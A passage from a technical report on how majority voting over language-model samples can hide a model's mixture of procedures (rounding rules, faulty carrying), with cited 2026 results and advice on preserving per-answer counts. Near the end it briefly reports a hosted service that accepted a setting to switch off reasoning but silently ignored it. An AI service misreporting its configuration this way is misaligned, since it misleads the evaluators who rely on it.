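| 101 | 98% | 4% |

The model uses the same mix of rounding rules in every row. But with 41 samples per vote, a tester who saw only the voted answers might conclude that it rounds half up and makes occasional errors.

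A low temperature hides the split further. At a temperature of 0.7, which Wang and colleagues used for PaLM, a 60/40 split at a single token becomes about 64/36, so a majority vote over 41 samples returns 3 about 97 per cent of the time.

Feng, Alonso and colleagues report in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) that voting error over a whole data set falls as a power law in the number of samples, n. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. On one question, the chance that the vote misses the model's most common answer falls exponentially with n. But it falls more slowly when the leading answer's margin is small, and a data set usually contains some questions with very small margins. If small margins are as common as larger ones, the average chance of a miss falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

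Blend-ASC, a self-consistency method, draws more samples on difficult questions. Questions on which a model divides its answers almost evenly between two procedures would be among those needing the most. If a service reported how many samples it had used, that number would be a clue to the hidden split.

### A minority rule that wins every vote

In the second example, a model uses all three rounding rules, and half-up is the most common:

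| Procedure | Weight | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-up | 40% | 3 | 4 |
| Half-to-even | 35% | 2 | 4 |
| Truncation | 25% | 2 | 3 |
| **Most frequent answer** | | **2 (60%)** | **4 (75%)** |

Voting returns 2 for 2.5 and 4 for 3.5, which matches half-to-even rounding, although the model uses that rule in only about a third of samples. Half-to-even's answers get the most votes because truncation also gives 2 for 2.5 and half-up also gives 4 for 3.5.

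Testing more positive numbers doesn't help. On every positive number, half-to-even agrees with at least one of the other two rules, so its answer has a majority whenever half-up and truncation each have a weight below half. This holds even with weights of 49 per cent half-up, 2 per cent half-to-even and 49 per cent truncation, although the vote would then need thousands of samples to produce the half-to-even answer reliably.

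Negative numbers do expose the mixture. Half-up and truncation both turn −3.5 into −3, while half-to-even gives −4. The vote returns −3, which half-to-even does not predict.

### A voted procedure that no sample follows

Voting can also produce a pattern that matches none of the procedures in the mixture. Suppose a model uses three faulty methods of addition equally often, each of which forgets the carry out of one column. In the table, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one:

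| Procedure | 147 + 235 | 252 + 163 | 621 + 714 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the carry out of the hundreds | 1 (382) | 1 (415) | 0 (335) |
| Forgets the carry out of the tens | 1 (382) | 0 (315) | 1 (1335) |
| Forgets the carry out of the units | 0 (372) | 1 (415) | 1 (1335) |
| **Most frequent answer** | **1 (382)** | **1 (415)** | **1 (1335)** |

Two thirds of the samples are right on each problem, so the vote gets all three problems right. No sample comes from a procedure that carries correctly, but a tester would conclude from the votes that the model carries correctly.

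The problem shows up in a sum that needs all three carries. For 678 + 567, the three methods give 245, 1145 and 1235. None gives the right answer, 1245, so voting can't select it, however many samples are taken.

### When voting is the right tool

None of this matters to someone who only wants the sum of 147 and 235. Voting has improved the model for that purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the right answer can still win the vote when the model has only a 30 per cent chance of giving it, if the wrong answers are scattered. For example, there might be seven wrong answers with a 10 per cent chance each.

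Agreement between different methods is also evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two methods are each right 80 per cent of the time, make mistakes independently, and give the same wrong answer in one tenth of the cases where both are wrong. When they agree, the answer is right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.004), or more than 99 per cent. If they instead make all the same mistakes, they always agree, and the probability stays at 80 per cent.

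*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by deliberately mixing two methods: having the model reason in ordinary language, and having it write a program that a computer runs to get the answer. The two methods tend to produce different errors. Written reasoning may contain an arithmetic slip such as 53 − 35 = 8, while a program may divide where it should take a remainder.

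They tested five models on 500 problems from each of five data sets, covering mathematics, finance and tables. The average results were:

| Method | Samples per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One written solution | 1 | 81.4% |
| One program | 1 | 78.5% |
| Vote over written solutions | 40 | 84.6% |
| Vote over programs | 40 | 82.9% |
| Vote over 20 of each | 40 | 85.6% |
| Stop when a written solution and a program agree, or one answer has a clear lead | 4.3 | 85.4% |

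Mixing the methods raised the accuracy of a full vote by only about one percentage point. Its larger benefit was to cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 9.3. In 78.6 per cent of cases, the first written solution and the first program agreed, so two samples were enough.

When the two methods agreed on a wrong answer, the error usually came from the same misreading. In one case, both answers counted the year a business broke even as its first profitable year. Saparkhan and colleagues conclude that voting mostly removes slips, not mistaken ideas about the problem. In this report's terms, voting reduces noise within a procedure but can't correct a faulty procedure that most samples share.

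Their mixture is also easier to study than a hidden one because the experimenter chooses the weights and knows which method produced each answer. An experimenter who keeps a record of the methods can trace a disagreement to its source.

### When voting amplifies an error

If a faulty procedure gives the most common answer, voting makes the model wrong more often than sampling once. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30 per cent of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50 per cent. A vote over 64 samples is then right only about 3 per cent of the time.

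Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. He drew at least 64 samples per question from two small models:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
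| Accuracy of the vote where agreement was highest | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Average accuracy rose because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. These models scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so voting would probably do harm less often with a stronger model or easier questions.

High agreement is also a poor guide to correctness in some larger models. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and points out that agreement can come from a shared bias, a memorised shortcut or a preference for an option's position. Choosing by position is a candidate procedure, and reordering the options is a discriminating input for it. A model that chooses this way should pick whichever option now occupies the old position, rather than the same option in its new position. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency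 Never Notices* that reordering the options in Ding's study lowered the accuracy of the voted answers from 50 to 29 per cent.

Althoubi's own experiment examined whether written reasoning makes repeated errors more common. He used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model, and drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems. His *collision index* is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

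C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With reasoning on, the index was higher in all ten comparisons of model and data set. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, for example, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so repeated errors could decide the vote on fewer problems. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on MATH-500 whether or not the models reasoned.

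A faulty procedure that a model uses consistently should produce a high collision index, whereas random slips should usually produce a low one. But the index can't show how many procedures the model is using. Ten wrong answers divided equally between two values give an index of 0.44, while seven identical answers and three unrelated ones give 0.47. The tester needs the count of each answer to tell these cases apart.

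Combining different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

### Whether voting improves the reasoning

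A more accurate answer need not come from better reasoning. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried to measure both accuracy and reasoning quality on 100 GSM8K problems. He gave each problem to four models and voted over 1, 5 or 20 samples. He also asked for the answer without an explanation. He scored a model's written reasoning 0 if it led to the same answer, because the model apparently didn't need it, and 1 if it led to a different one. He calls the average score "faithfulness".

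| Model | Accuracy with 1 / 5 / 20 samples | Faithfulness with 1 / 5 / 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% / 90% / 86% | 0.540 / 0.510 / 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% / 74.3% / 74.3% | 0.270 / 0.891 / 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% / 99% / 98% | 0.440 / 0.476 / 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% / 86% / 83% | 0.260 / 0.212 / 0.217 |

The jump in average score from 0.270 to 0.891 points to a problem in the measurement. Each sample is a separate response to the same prompt, so the number of samples can't affect any one response. Since each response is scored separately, the average should be about the same for 1, 5 and 20 samples. Mehta's suggestion that Claude "overthinks" when it generates several solutions therefore doesn't fit the method. An accuracy of 74.3 per cent is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some responses were missing.

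The accuracy results are weak evidence too. Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant, and it would lose significance after a standard correction for the eight comparisons.

One of Mehta's examples asks how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Five samples gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the vote returned 12, which is wrong, and hid the two correct answers. Mehta attributes the error to rounding, but the model would also answer 12 if it counted each started hour as a full hour or repeated the hourly rate. Changing the time to 80 minutes would separate these possibilities, because the correct method gives $16, counting each started hour as a full hour gives $24, and repeating the rate gives $12.

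### Keeping the evidence

A tester can get the benefits of voting without losing the mixture by leaving the vote until last:

1. Save every complete response, along with the exact prompt, the model version and the sampling settings.
2. For each discriminating input, report how many samples gave each answer. Include answers that no candidate predicts and responses with no readable answer.
3. Classify the written reasoning by procedure, without showing the final answer to whoever does the classifying. Then compare the classes with the answers.
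4. Estimate the mixing weights and check them on new inputs.
5. Vote only among samples that used the same procedure.

The second step needs the count of each distinct answer, not just a record of whether each sample was right. If four of nine samples are right, the vote is wrong when the other five give the same answer and right when they all differ. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that the same record of right and wrong answers can fit different voting accuracies, while the full counts determine the accuracy exactly.

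The vote counts also show which winning answers might easily change with more sampling. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) sampled 16 outputs for each question, then 16 more for the 201 questions on which the leading answer was ahead by at most six votes. The winner changed on 33 of these questions, and on 29 of those 33 the original lead was two votes or fewer.

The third step needs some caution because a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. If responses that appear to round half up often give the answers truncation would give, either the classification or the reasoning is misleading. Some voting methods already use the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, Wan, Wu and colleagues score the quality of both when deciding whether to stop sampling. A tester could save the same information to help identify which algorithm produced each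 answer.

Voting only among samples that used the same procedure removes slips without combining different rules. In the rounding example, separate votes among the half-up, half-to-even and truncation samples would recover all three rows of the prediction table, whereas a single vote over all the samples produces only the half-to-even row.

### When a service returns only the winner

Some services may vote internally and return a single answer. The tester should first look for a setting that returns individual samples, and check that it works. Althoubi reports that when Bahuguna tried to switch off a hosted model's reasoning, the provider accepted the setting but ignored it.

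If no such setting exists, the tester can send the same prompt many times. When there are only two possible answers and the service always votes over 15 samples, a voted answer that appears 79 per cent of the time implies a 60/40 split among the individual samples. This works only for fairly even splits. With 41 samples per vote, a 75/25 split produces the more common answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so it looks almost the same as a model that never varies.

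It is better to ask the model to round 2.5 and 3.5 in one prompt. If the service compares whole answers, it votes between the pairs (3, 4), (2, 4) and (2, 3). With the weights from the second example, half-up's pair has the most support, at 40 per cent, and half-to-even no longer gains votes from the other rules. With 41 samples per vote, half-up's pair would win only about 60 per cent of the time, so repeating the prompt would show other pairs too, which is a sign of a mixture.

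Other services may choose one complete response instead of just a final answer. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) describes a method that returns the response closest in meaning to the others. The reasoning in that response may show how the model handled that sample, but not how often the model used the same procedure.

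If the tester can't investigate further, the claim should be about the service, not the model. For example, the claim "This service's voted answers follow half-to-even on positive numbers" could be true even if the model behind the service rarely uses that rule.
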